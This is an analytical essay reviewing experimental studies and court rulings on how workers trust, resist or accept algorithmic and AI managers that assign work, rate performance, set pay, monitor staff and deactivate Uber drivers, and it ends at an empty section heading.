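Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested whether an algorithm would ease that worry. For 15 days, they randomly assigned half of the pickers in an Alibaba warehouse experiment to receive lists from a person. The other half scanned a bar code and received lists on a handheld device, apparently chosen by an algorithm. In fact, the same rule assigned every list, and the researchers made sure that neither group got harder ones.

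Pickers who scanned the bar code rated the assignment process fairer by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also picked 15.6–17.9% more efficiently, and the gain lasted beyond the first day. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gain was largest among pickers who cared most about fairness at work. The experiment covered only 50 people, but Bai and colleagues got similar results from a separate group of warehouse workers. In an online study, Americans who imagined doing the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

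Since one rule produced all the lists, the gap in fairness ratings must include some error. The pickers who dealt with a person probably made most of that error, because they had reason to think he influenced their workload when he didn't. The pickers with the bar code correctly thought an algorithm was choosing.

The pickers might still have trusted the system just as much if Alibaba had programmed it to send the heaviest lists to the fastest pickers, because the bar code would have looked the same. Bai and colleagues kept the rule constant, so their experiment cannot show whether pickers would have noticed a change. The pickers were also paid by the hour, so most of the benefit from their extra speed went to the warehouse.

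An even-handed algorithm can also assign work badly. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies. Managers assigned cases to 39 analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to another 56. The algorithm spread the work more evenly and took account of deadlines and each case's complexity.

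By the end of the year, analysts had finished about 40% of the cases that managers assigned. The rate was about 5 percentage points lower for cases that the algorithm assigned. That estimate is shaky, since a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the method of assignment made no difference. Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. They also point out that managers had fewer analysts than usual to choose from, which may have improved their choices.

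Bai and colleagues changed only who seemed to be assigning the work. Ferreira and Cermeño León changed the assignments themselves but did not measure trust. An analyst in Peru might have been right to trust the algorithm to divide cases evenly but wrong to trust it to send her cases she could handle.

Fairness is harder to judge when the same people keep getting the same jobs. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Min Kyung Lee also ran the 2018 study of four managerial decisions. Five interviewees worked with systems that the researchers classed as managers because staff were expected to follow the output unless they had a reason not to.

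One of the five, a crew member at a multinational chain, wondered why the software always put the same colleague at the bar. He could see that some rule was at work and guessed that it went by speed or skill, but he couldn't check his guess or tell whether the rule was fair. By contrast, Alibaba's pick lists were random, according to Delve, so a picker's bad luck would tend to even out. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers in the crew member's position need to see and challenge patterns over time, and that explaining one shift's assignment would not help much.

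Across these five cases, people said the system was presumed correct. Anyone could follow it without giving a reason, but a recruiting director said that choosing another option "feels like the decision that needs defending". A recruiter who accepts every recommendation may therefore only want to avoid an argument with his team, even if he appears to trust the system.

The crew member described compliance without trust more plainly, saying that staff followed the system for a while when someone came to check, then went back to working as they liked.

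Staff may also trust such a system too little. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the software disrupted everyone else's work. Managers could see how the assignments fitted together, while most workers saw only their own. An instruction that seems pointless to one worker may make sense for the whole site, even if it isn't good for that worker.

Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. The recruiting director and a marketing manager used recommendations to make their own decisions, so they were more like people taking advice than like a crew member on a rota.

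### Rating work

In Lee's 2018 stories, people trusted an algorithm least when it evaluated a call-centre worker's calls. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied a real call centre, run by a large lender in Asia, where an AI evaluated employees' calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments. The month-long experiment involved 265 recent recruits.

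Each recruit made 100 calls a day and received a daily email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. An AI system produced the feedback for about half of the recruits, and experienced managers produced it for the rest. Separately, the company randomly decided whether the email named the AI or a manager as the source, so about half of the recruits were misinformed about who was evaluating them.

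The table gives the average amount each recruit collected per day, in local currency.

| | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| **AI produced the feedback** | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| **Manager produced the feedback** | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Recruits collected 12.9% more when the AI produced their feedback, but 5.4% less when the email said that the AI had produced it. The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and suggested more ways to fix each one. The company had found in a pilot that the AI was wrong about fewer than 1% of the mistakes it identified.

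At the end of the month, recruits rated how much they trusted the quality of the feedback. Ratings were 4.7 points higher when the AI had actually produced the feedback and 0.8 points lower when the email named the AI as its source. The content of the feedback therefore affected trust about six times as much as the source named in the email.

Tong and colleagues argue that recruits were biased against AI, because they thought its feedback was worse when it was better. Naming AI as the source did push trust in the wrong direction, but recruits also trusted the better feedback much more without knowing who had really produced it. This is good evidence that workers' trust can respond to how well an AI manager performs. It probably helped that recruits could try the suggested wording on the next day's calls and hear how borrowers reacted.

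Telling recruits that their feedback came from an AI also made them more afraid of losing their jobs to it, by about 2.5 points. Tong and colleagues treat this as another misperception, because the company was using the AI to help its staff, not replace them. But in a footnote they call the fear valid, citing a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI. A recruit could reasonably think that the feedback was excellent and that the company might later use the same system to replace her.

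Telling recruits that their feedback came from an AI reduced collections among those in their first three months at the company, but had no clear effect on those who had been there for four to seven months. Neither group had received AI feedback before, so familiarity with it doesn't explain the difference. Tong and colleagues suggest that the longer-serving employees had more connections in the company and felt better protected. If so, the fear of replacement may have done more harm than doubts about the feedback, although each comparison involved only part of a fairly small sample.

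The recruits who performed best received AI feedback that they were told came from a manager. A company that cared only about collections would have a reason to copy this. Its staff would then trust the feedback about as much as it deserved, but only because the company had misled them about where it came from.

The stakes were also lower than in many evaluations, because the managers in the experiment only trained staff and the human resources department kept control of promotions and dismissals. People might trust the same analysis less if it could get them fired.

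### Ratings that come as a surprise

Workers accept a score at the end of a shift more easily if they expected it. Miller's *New Research Explores How AI Can Build Trust in Knowledge Work* describes a 2025 study by Allen Brown and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in which 140 people did caregiving tasks in an online simulation of home healthcare. The researchers varied whether people received automated feedback as they worked and how uncertain the tasks were. An algorithm then rated everyone on their actual performance.

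People who had received feedback found the rating more trustworthy. They had a better sense of the quality of their work, so the rating surprised them less. Feedback had the greatest effect when the tasks were uncertain. The participants were not carers, and a simulation leaves out most of what makes care work hard to judge.

Since the ratings reflected real performance, the extra trust was probably deserved. But feedback could also prepare people to accept an unfair rating. For example, software might give a carer no credit for the time she spends calming a confused patient. If she gets alerts all day that she is behind schedule, a low score in the evening will not surprise her, even though the alerts and the score both ignore the same work. Brown's study did not test this, because every participant's rating was based on performance.

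### Awards given at random

As in the personality-test experiment, people judge a manager partly by whether its decision favoured them. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 people in the United States into online teams of three. Each team worked on a problem together, believing that a manager would then choose the best player to receive an extra £0.50. The supposed manager was a human or an AI, presented as male, female or of no stated gender, but the winner was actually chosen at random.

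Before the task, participants rated every type of manager at around 7 out of 10 for fairness. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, and losers rated theirs lower on all three. None of the managers had shown any skill at spotting talent, so winners and losers were wrong to rate them differently.

The error was understandable, because someone who thinks she played best and then wins has seen what looks like good judgment. But even a perfectly accurate manager would have disappointed two of every three players, so a worker can learn very little about a manager from one award, whether or not she gets it.

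Among both men and women, female AI managers lost the most when they refused someone the award. A follow-up suggests that this result depends heavily on how the AI is presented. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) repeated the task with 2,505 people, all with an AI manager.

In one experiment, participants read a description that called the AI "she", "he" or "the manager", and the stated gender made no difference to their ratings. In the other, they saw a face. The researchers had created the faces by showing volunteers pairs of blurry images, asking which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and averaging the chosen images. Participants trusted AI managers more when they saw the face as feminine than when they saw it as masculine, mainly after winning the award. Both results differ from the 2025 experiment,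 in which femininity was a disadvantage.

The effect of winning was much more stable, appearing in all three experiments. In the experiment with faces, it explained about 7% of the variation in trust, compared with 0.6% for the perceived gender of the face.

The written descriptions also presented the AI as either confident and capable or hesitant and in need of guidance. Among people who didn't get the award, those who had read that their manager was capable rated it as fairer and more trustworthy than those who had read that it was hesitant. The researchers had made up both descriptions, and the award was random either way. An employer might soften reactions to bad news by describing its software as capable, without improving the software.

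### Ratings that set pay

The most detailed experiment on AI managers and pay took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 people who already played the game. The workers first rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced players. In each of three rounds, each worker then had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker on the same three levels, and the worker received a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

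The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager:

- a human, who was another participant and had been among the first to pass a practice session;
- a human who saw an AI's recommendation before giving each rating;
- a rule-based AI, which judged how quickly workers progressed through the steps needed to make the pickaxe;
- a decision-tree AI, which had learned from ratings that online workers gave to videos of people playing.

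Workers with either kind of AI manager saw a robot and a message that their manager was an AI program. Workers with either kind of human manager saw a human figure and were not told whether an AI was advising the manager.

The average wage follows from how often each manager gave each rating:

average wage = (share rated intermediate × 20 cents) + (share rated advanced × 50 cents)

Human managers rated 32% of attempts intermediate and 46% advanced, so they paid 0.32 × 20 + 0.46 × 50 = 29.4 cents per round. The table repeats the calculation for the other managers. The last row shows what workers would have earned if their own ratings had set their pay.

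| Source of the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average wage per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 38% less than human managers did, and the decision-tree AI paid about 63% less. Dong and colleagues round these figures to 40% and 60%.

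The rule-based AI paid less because it almost never rated anyone advanced and gave nearly everyone the middle rating instead. It rated people as beginners less often than the human managers did.

After each rating, workers scored how fair it was. Under human managers, these scores depended heavily on how the rating compared with the worker's self-rating. In the researchers' statistical model, fairness scores were 0.72 higher when the manager agreed with the self-rating than when the manager rated the worker lower, and 1.30 higher when the manager rated the worker above it. Under the rule-based AI, these differences were less than half as large, at 0.31 and 0.61.

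Overall, workers thought the rule-based AI was about as fair as a human, even though it paid them less, and they reported no clear loss of motivation. They showed no clear sign of this weaker response when a human gave the ratings with the AI's advice. That suggests workers were reacting to who delivered the rating rather than to whether software had influenced it.

Workers rated the decision-tree AI as less fair than human managers, and their motivation fell. They accepted the other AI, which had the same robot and the same message, so the label alone can't explain the difference. Workers objected to something about how the decision-tree AI treated them.

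### Silent exploitation

Dong and colleagues think that people see algorithms as objective and without intentions, so a low rating from one feels less like an insult. This is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that people expect AI managers to be consistent but uncaring. The researchers warn that because workers' anger has helped to limit how badly employers treat them, AI managers that provoke less anger could make "silent exploitation" possible.

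The experiment leaves doubt about whether the rule-based AI exploited anyone. We can't say that it underpaid workers without knowing how well they played. Dong and colleagues compare its ratings with those of human managers and with workers' own, but either could be wrong. People often misjudge their own skill, and human managers may have been generous, since they received a flat 50 cents per round however high their ratings. The statistical results are consistent with such generosity. The rule-based AI was clearly less likely than human managers to rate workers higher than they rated themselves, but there was no clear evidence that it was more likely to rate them lower.

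Even so, the AI's ratings don't look very accurate. It put 88% of attempts in one category, while workers and human managers saw a much wider range of skill. If some players were advanced, the AI rarely rated them that way. The game server recorded workers' movements, the materials they gathered and how long they took, so researchers could compare each manager's ratings with a record of play. The paper's case for exploitation would be much stronger if the best players had earned 20 cents from the AI and 50 from a human.

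The fairness scores have the same gap in evidence. Workers reacted to the difference between the manager's rating and their own opinion of themselves, and they reacted less strongly when the manager was an AI. This weaker reaction may be a blind spot, but it could also make some workers' judgments more accurate, because a worker who overrates herself will think an accurate manager is unfair. Calibrated workers would object when a rating was lower than their performance deserved, and the experiment did not measure that.

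The comparison between managers also groups together different experiences. With the rule-based AI, being rated lower than expected usually meant being called intermediate instead of advanced and still earning 20 cents. With human managers, it more often meant being called a beginner and earning nothing. The AI could rate almost no one above their own estimate except workers who had called themselves beginners. They made up 8% of the whole sample, which would be about eight of the AI's 98 workers if the share was the same.

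People may react more strongly to getting nothing. Workers thought the decision-tree AI, which gave the most beginner ratings (47%), was unfair, but not the rule-based AI, which gave the fewest (11%). This would explain why workers accepted a drop from 29 cents to 18 but objected to a drop to 11. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger cut, the way the decision-tree AI judged play, or both may have mattered.

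The experiment also involved no pay cuts. Each worker had one kind of manager throughout and did not see what other managers paid, so workers under the rule-based AI did not know that the wage they tolerated was lower than a human would have given them. However, an employee whose bonus falls by 40% after her company installs new software can see the difference on her payslip.

The money at stake was also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Over three rounds, the average worker also earned about 88 cents in bonuses from a human manager and 54 cents from the rule-based AI, for totals of $8.68 and $8.34, a difference of about 4%. Workers might defend their interests more strongly if a rating decided whether they could pay their rent.

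Dong and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their workers were 26 years old on average, and 70% were men. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, long enough to show first reactions but not whether people would become suspicious after months of identical ratings. Human managers and the rule-based AI received almost the same average fairness scores, but given the margin of error, workers may still see the AI as somewhat less fair.

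Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people react less strongly to an AI's decisions than to a human's. Li and Bitterly found a weaker reaction in their imagined workplaces, but Dong's 2024 experiment with personality tests did not.

Cui and Yasseri found a muted reaction to AI managers among women but not among men. They asked players how much they had contributed compared with their teammates. Among women who missed the award, each extra point of perceived contribution lowered the manager's fairness rating by 0.75 points if the manager was human and 0.44 if it was an AI. Among men, the figures were 0.38 and 0.44, so men judged an AI at least as harshly. This does not fit well with a general theory of muted reactions to AI, especially since most of the workers in the Minecraft study were men.

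The danger that Dong and colleagues describe is still realistic. If a company gives almost everyone a middling score, each person can attribute it to an ordinary performance, and nobody has an obvious manager to blame. The Minecraft workers could not talk to one another, but in a real workplace, colleagues who compared ratings might soon find out that hardly anyone was getting the top one.

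## Trust when AI monitors, penalises and dismisses

An AI manager needs data to rate, fine or dismiss workers, and much of it comes from watching them work. Two teams of psychologists have tested whether people would rather be watched by software or by a person, and got nearly opposite results.

### Who does the watching

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* that people accept tracking more readily when only software handles the data. In the first of their five experiments, 117 undergraduates chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a standardised test. Both versions would record data such as the time they spent on each question, and text them feedback as they worked. An algorithm would analyse the data in one version, and a human analyst would in the other. About 79% of the students picked the algorithm.

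In the second experiment, 215 MBA students considered two job offers with the same pay, in the same city and industry. Both companies made employees wear badges that tracked their social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 if an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.66 if an analyst did. They also expected to feel freer under the algorithm and to worry less about what others thought of them. Raveendhran and Fast conclude that people dislike tracking partly because they fear that others will judge them badly, and that they don't expect software to judge them.

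Neither job appealed to the students much. When the researchers repeated the study with a third company that did no monitoring, participants liked that company best. In a later experiment, 82% of people who imagined a job without monitoring liked their situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined being tracked by software and about 41% of those who imagined being tracked by a person.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people felt less free when an algorithm was watching them than when a person was. In one of their four experiments, 117 people at a US university met in small groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. Some groups believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. Both appeared in the call as a name with no video, and the "AI" was a Zoom account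 the researchers had created.

After three minutes, every group received a written message saying it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Participants then worked alone for five minutes, listing attractions for their park. Those monitored by the AI listed 6.2 on average, and those monitored by the assistant listed 7.7. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 12% of the AI group criticised the monitoring and nobody in the other group did. The AI group also rated their autonomy lower, at 3.91 out of 7 compared with 4.61.

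The evidence is weak for Schlund and Zitek's view that the shorter lists were a form of resistance. Feeling less autonomous statistically explained the complaints but not the drop in output. People may have produced less because the AI's message unsettled them. In an earlier version of the experiment, one student wrote that the message made the task more stressful and less creative.

Every group received the same message regardless of how many ideas it had, so participants had good reason to doubt the monitoring whether the AI or the research assistant did it. The research assistant attracted no criticism, so if participants trusted either monitor too much, it was probably the human.

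### Informing workers or judging them

The two teams gave people different reasons for the monitoring. The undergraduates' app was meant to help them do better on a test, while the account in the Zoom call told people they were falling short. Workers might welcome monitoring by software when it informs them but not when it judges them.

Schlund and Zitek tested this idea by asking 814 people to imagine selling products by phone. An algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. In a similar, earlier test by Raveendhran and Fast, 1,101 employed adults imagined wearing a badge at work. Some read that the company would use data from the badge only to give them feedback, and others that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. The table gives average ratings on scales from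 1 to 7.

| Purpose of the monitoring | Felt autonomy in sales job: algorithm | Felt autonomy in sales job: human | Acceptance of badge: algorithm | Acceptance of badge: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for the worker | 3.18 | 3.03 | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Evaluation or personnel decisions | 2.49 | 2.85 | 2.91 | 2.59 |

In the sales job, people felt less autonomous when the algorithm evaluated them than when a human did, but there was no clear difference when the algorithm or human gave them feedback. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern, although chance could explain the gap under evaluation.

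The badge experiment doesn't fit this pattern. People accepted the badge more readily when an algorithm analysed the data than when a person did, even if the company would use the results in personnel decisions. The preference for software was slightly smaller in that case (0.32 points compared with 0.47), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both teams found that people mind monitoring more when it is used to judge them, but that alone cannot explain why one team's participants preferred software and the other's preferred a person.

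The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the difference, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy scale from Raveendhran and Fast. A more likely explanation is who made the decisions. In the badge story, an algorithm analysed the data but "your company" made the decisions, whereas in the sales story the algorithm itself seemed to evaluate the worker. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people who accept tracking by software may still object if software makes personnel decisions on its own. Neither team separately varied who monitors and who decides, so this explanation is a guess.

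Workers' preference for being tracked by an algorithm may also depend on which behaviour it tracks. Many people would be embarrassed if a colleague studied whom they chat to, while a salesperson may worry more that software will misread a difficult call. But when Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,003 people to imagine a call centre that offered staff a smartwatch programme, participants again preferred the version run by an algorithm, whether it tracked their work or their health. The programme was optional, and participants who read about work tracking were told that it raised bonuses by 40% on average, so it may have seemed more like a perk than surveillance.

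People who feel less judged by software can easily trust it too much. Participants in the smartwatch study expected feedback from the algorithm to be more trustworthy and objective than feedback from a person, though not clearly better in quality. They knew nothing about how either analysed the data. A worker who relaxes because no colleague is watching may let the system record things she would not tell her boss, and her boss may eventually see them. Raveendhran and Fast warn people to consider more than how tracking feels before they accept it.

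### Reducing people to numbers

People are more suspicious when an algorithm decides what happens to them. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked 199 US adults to judge a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the fairness of the process 4.92 out of 7 when division managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They objected to the algorithm about as much for promotions as for layoffs.

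Participants guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6. But they thought it gave less weight to qualities such as leadership skills and attitude towards clients, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the fairness gap. Newman and colleagues call this perceived fault reductionism, meaning that an algorithm seems to turn people into numbers and miss the context needed to interpret them.

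In a further study, 197 students read about a performance review that covered much more than sales figures. Employees recorded a video to explain their year and put their results in context, and either a manager or an algorithm evaluated the video and the other data. Students still rated the algorithm as less fair than the manager (3.87 compared with 4.35). They also agreed more strongly that the review would "just reduce me to a number" when the algorithm did it, even though both reviewers had the same information. Students seem to have doubted that an algorithm could use the video properly.

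The gap shrank when Newman and colleagues surveyed people about their own employer. They told 1,654 staff at a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The staff already knew changes to human resources practices were coming. They rated an algorithm 3.35 for fairness and a human team 3.52, a gap of only 0.17. The criteria made more difference, with a process based on leadership skills, attitudes and potential scoring 0.28 points higher than one based on profitability, hours and completed projects. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and the process was hypothetical, so the survey can't show how staff would react to losing a job.

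It is hard to say whether people who think this way trust algorithms too little. Many workplace systems use little more than hours, output and customer ratings, so a worker is right to expect one of these to overlook her circumstances. The students also assumed that an algorithm would make poor use of the information it had. That may have been a fair judgment of most software in 2020, but AI models can now follow a spoken explanation, so workers who still assume this could underrate a newer system.

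Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's decision did not remove the objection. Newman and colleagues presented 189 people with four ways of setting annual bonuses. In one, an algorithm chose each bonus and the human resources team could adjust it by up to 10%. Participants judged the two processes that relied mainly on an algorithm, including this one, as less fair than the two that relied mainly on people. They were more comfortable when the team decided first and could then consult an algorithm.

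Participants had a sensible reason to care about the order. Suppose an algorithm awards $500 to an employee who spent the year covering for a sick colleague, and the team thinks she deserves $800. If the team can change the award by at most 10%, they can give her only $550.

The same perception may affect how people behave under surveillance. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that a loss of context shapes whether online workers comply with monitoring, find ways to alter it or resist it. Their evidence comes from a three-round survey of 435 people in Europe, according to the paper's listing. Such a survey can show which attitudes go together more easily than what causes them.

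### Choosing an algorithm or a manager

Most of these participants gave opinions about decisions that would never affect them. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) gave people a financial reason to choose carefully. They recruited 744 people in the United States as workers. The workers solved visual puzzles in one task and counted zeros in a grid in another. A third task, the "job", mixed the two. An algorithm or another participant acting as a manager would then hire either the worker or a rival, based on their gender and their scores on the first two tasks. The worker hired received an extra 50 pence.

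In the basic version of the experiment, 47% of workers chose to have the algorithm decide and 53% chose the manager. With about 250 workers in the group, a split this close is compatible with no preference. *Management Science* later published a version of the paper, also called *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, whose summary no longer mentions that workers chose the manager more often.

The algorithm picked the stronger worker in 67% of its decisions, compared with 56% for the managers. Exactly one worker in each pair gets the job whoever decides, so a more accurate algorithm raises the chances of strong workers and lowers those of weak ones. Choosing the manager can therefore make sense for a weaker worker. Consistent with this, workers who were more confident in their own performance chose the algorithm more often.

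Gender complicated the choice. Women did better at the job than men with the same scores on the first two tasks, so the algorithm learned to favour them. It predicted each worker's job score with this formula:

predicted score = (0.33 × puzzle score) + (0.39 × counting score) + 2.6, minus 0.35 for a man

A woman who scored 4 on the puzzles and 6 on the counting gets a prediction of 1.32 + 2.34 + 2.6 = 6.26. A man who scored 5 and 6 gets 1.65 + 2.34 + 2.6 − 0.35 = 6.24. The algorithm hires the woman, although the man did better on the puzzles and equally well on the counting.

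Workers overestimated the share of men among those hired, especially by the algorithm. They predicted that men would make up 52% of the algorithm's hires and 56% of the managers', but in the pairs that Dargnies and colleagues used, the figures were about 15% and 44%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, because the researchers had paired people with similar scores, which made gender decisive more often. With random pairs, men would have made up about 47% of the algorithm's hires, only 5 points below the workers' prediction.

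Men who cared only about the 50 pence therefore had a reason to avoid the algorithm, and women who did had a reason to choose it, but neither knew this. When Dargnies and colleagues told a separate group that the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it, although some women in that group would have been better off with the version that used gender. A third group saw the formula itself, and 51% chose the algorithm, which was not clearly different from the 47% who chose it without an explanation.

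Workers may even prefer an algorithm to a human boss when they are dismissed. In a 2023 laboratory experiment, either a human boss or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always chose the less productive worker, while human bosses could choose either. Across a broad range of tasks, dismissed workers reacted more negatively to a human's decision than to the algorithm's, and this reaction was stronger among spiteful people.

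This result seems to contradict Newman's, but the two algorithms were very different. Newman's participants had to imagine how an algorithm might weigh "a variety of factors" in a layoff. The laboratory algorithm followed a single rule, and personal dislike could not affect its decisions. When a boss fires a worker at his own discretion, she may suspect, perhaps correctly, that he disliked her. Real dismissals rarely involve output that a computer can measure so cleanly, so an employee fired by software may worry both that it failed to measure what mattered about her work and that someone chose its criteria to get rid of people like her.

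### Why people overlook unfair algorithms

Workers may trust software too much when it penalises them, mainly because it seems neutral. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, ran three studies of decisions about who gets something scarce, such as a job. People valued impartiality and thought AI was more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred a human to decide. When the researchers drew attention to possible human bias, they preferred AI.

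That reversal required no change in the AI. A company could make its staff more willing to accept a hiring program by mentioning prejudiced managers at the start of the announcement, even if the program was trained on those managers' decisions.

*Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that when decisions left women or racial minorities worse off, people were less likely to see bias if an algorithm had made the decisions than if a human had. Members of the disadvantaged groups showed the same tendency. The paper's explanation was that people expect an algorithm to ignore who someone is and apply the same rules to everyone.

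Newman's participants held much the same belief, that a program ignores personal context, and complained about it. Such a program seems unfair to workers who want a manager to consider their circumstances, but it seems like a safeguard to those worried about prejudice. The belief can therefore lead workers to trust the program too little in one situation and too much in another.

Applying one rule to everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The hiring formula, for example, takes 0.35 points from every man. Removing gender from a formula may not fix this, because other information can stand in for gender. Dargnies and colleagues cite research on a social network's advertising system that was supposed to be gender-neutral but showed an ad to men more often because that was more cost-effective. Workers can detect this kind of bias only by comparing results across groups, but a rejected applicant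 sees only her own result.

Even when people recognise discrimination, they are less angry about it when an algorithm, rather than a person, is responsible. Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, found this in reactions to companies that discriminated against women in hiring, mainly because people didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. People were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

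People are less outraged when software discriminates against women in hiring than when a person does, partly because they correctly believe that software doesn't dislike women. But the rejected applicants lose the same jobs either way, and the company chose the software and could have tested it. It is therefore easier to justify being less angry at the program than blaming the employer less. Reactions to low ratings in the Minecraft experiment were similarly muted.

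*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) reports that human-like traits can also soften people's reactions when an algorithmic manager breaks its commitments. Its authors worry that such traits could undermine accountability. For example, a worker might forgive a friendly chatbot for a missing bonus even though the bonus remains unpaid.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments in which a supervisor told participants to do something unethical. Participants were less willing to obey an AI than a human, including in an experiment with real money at stake. The researchers link this to a belief that an AI has less of a mind than a human does.

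An explicit instruction gives people an obvious chance to refuse. Software can discriminate by quietly lowering some workers' scores without instructing anyone to do anything wrong, so a workforce could reject an AI's unethical orders and still fail to notice discrimination against its own members.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Several drivers who lost their Uber accounts have tested in court how far they could trust what the company told them about its decisions. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, with support from a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour under European data-protection law.

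Uber's software looks for patterns that may indicate fraud. The company accused the drivers of offences such as using software to manipulate its app, and deactivated their accounts. Its messages described the alleged fraud only in general terms, so a driver who hadn't cheated could not tell which trips had caused suspicion and could not explain them.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It said specialist staff in Kraków, Poland, investigated the software's warnings, and two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the staff contributed to the decisions or how qualified they were to make them, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers.

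The ruling shows that a count of human approvals can be misleading. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers see the same warning and neither hears the driver's side. Most companies in the Eurobarometer poll said that people take the decisions, and Uber could have said the same about these deactivations.

Uber also argued that explaining its system in detail would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The concern about evasion has some merit, since a driver who knows exactly what triggers a warning can avoid triggering it. The court still ruled that secrecy could not justify denying people a proper explanation for losing their work, and it ordered Uber to provide one. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it scored drivers' fraud risk and profiled their earnings.

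These cases concerned the drivers' right to information, so they don't establish how often the fraud software was wrong, and neither does the quality of the human review. But a driver who trusted Uber's decisions because experts had supposedly examined each case was relying on a safeguard that Uber failed to show was effective. Other drivers could have learned this from the ruling, but only years after the deactivations.

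In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not fully complied with the order to give the drivers explanations, and told it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

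## What workers can learn from working under the system

Few workers take the company behind an AI manager to court, so most learn about the system from the job itself, through its offers, payments, ratings and warnings. They learn more about whether it is reliable than about whether it serves their interests. If an app offers a courier $9 for an order, she can see within the hour whether it paid her $9. But to judge whether $9 was a good deal, she would need to know what the customer paid, what the app offered other couriers and what the company designed the app to maximise.

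### What workers see

When Uber and Lyft drivers received a ride request, they could see the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and had 15 seconds to accept, according to *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015). The apps also showed drivers their own ratings and coloured the areas where "surge pricing" had raised fares. But Uber did not show drivers the destination or fare before they accepted, according to *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016). Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding the destination can stop drivers from discriminating against certain places, but it can also lead drivers to accept trips that lose money.

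The table lists typical signals in four jobs, though systems differ and have changed over the years.

| Worker | What she sees | What she usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Ride requests, surge areas, payments, her rating and acceptance rate | Why the app chose her for a trip, which passenger gave which rating |
| Courier | Orders she can accept, the pay for each, warnings about lateness | The customer's full price, the orders and pay that others get |
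| Freelancer | Her score, invitations from clients, completed contracts | How the platform calculates the score, the searches in which clients never reached her name |
| Warehouse worker | Instructions on a scanner, her hourly rate, warnings about idle time | How the system divides tasks among colleagues, the changes managers make to records |

None of these workers can see the objective the company gave its software or the other decisions the software could have made. A courier who waits 20 minutes for an order can't tell whether there were no orders or the app sent them all to other couriers.

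Workers learn something about their own interests. A driver knows how tired she is and can work out what she earned per hour after fuel. When that figure falls, she has much more trouble finding out why, because demand may have dropped, more drivers may have joined or the company may have changed its formula. Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* cites research by Veena Dubal on ride-hail drivers who expected a predictable hourly wage, but whose pay changed from minute to minute under rules they couldn't see.

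### Fifty correct payments and one receipt

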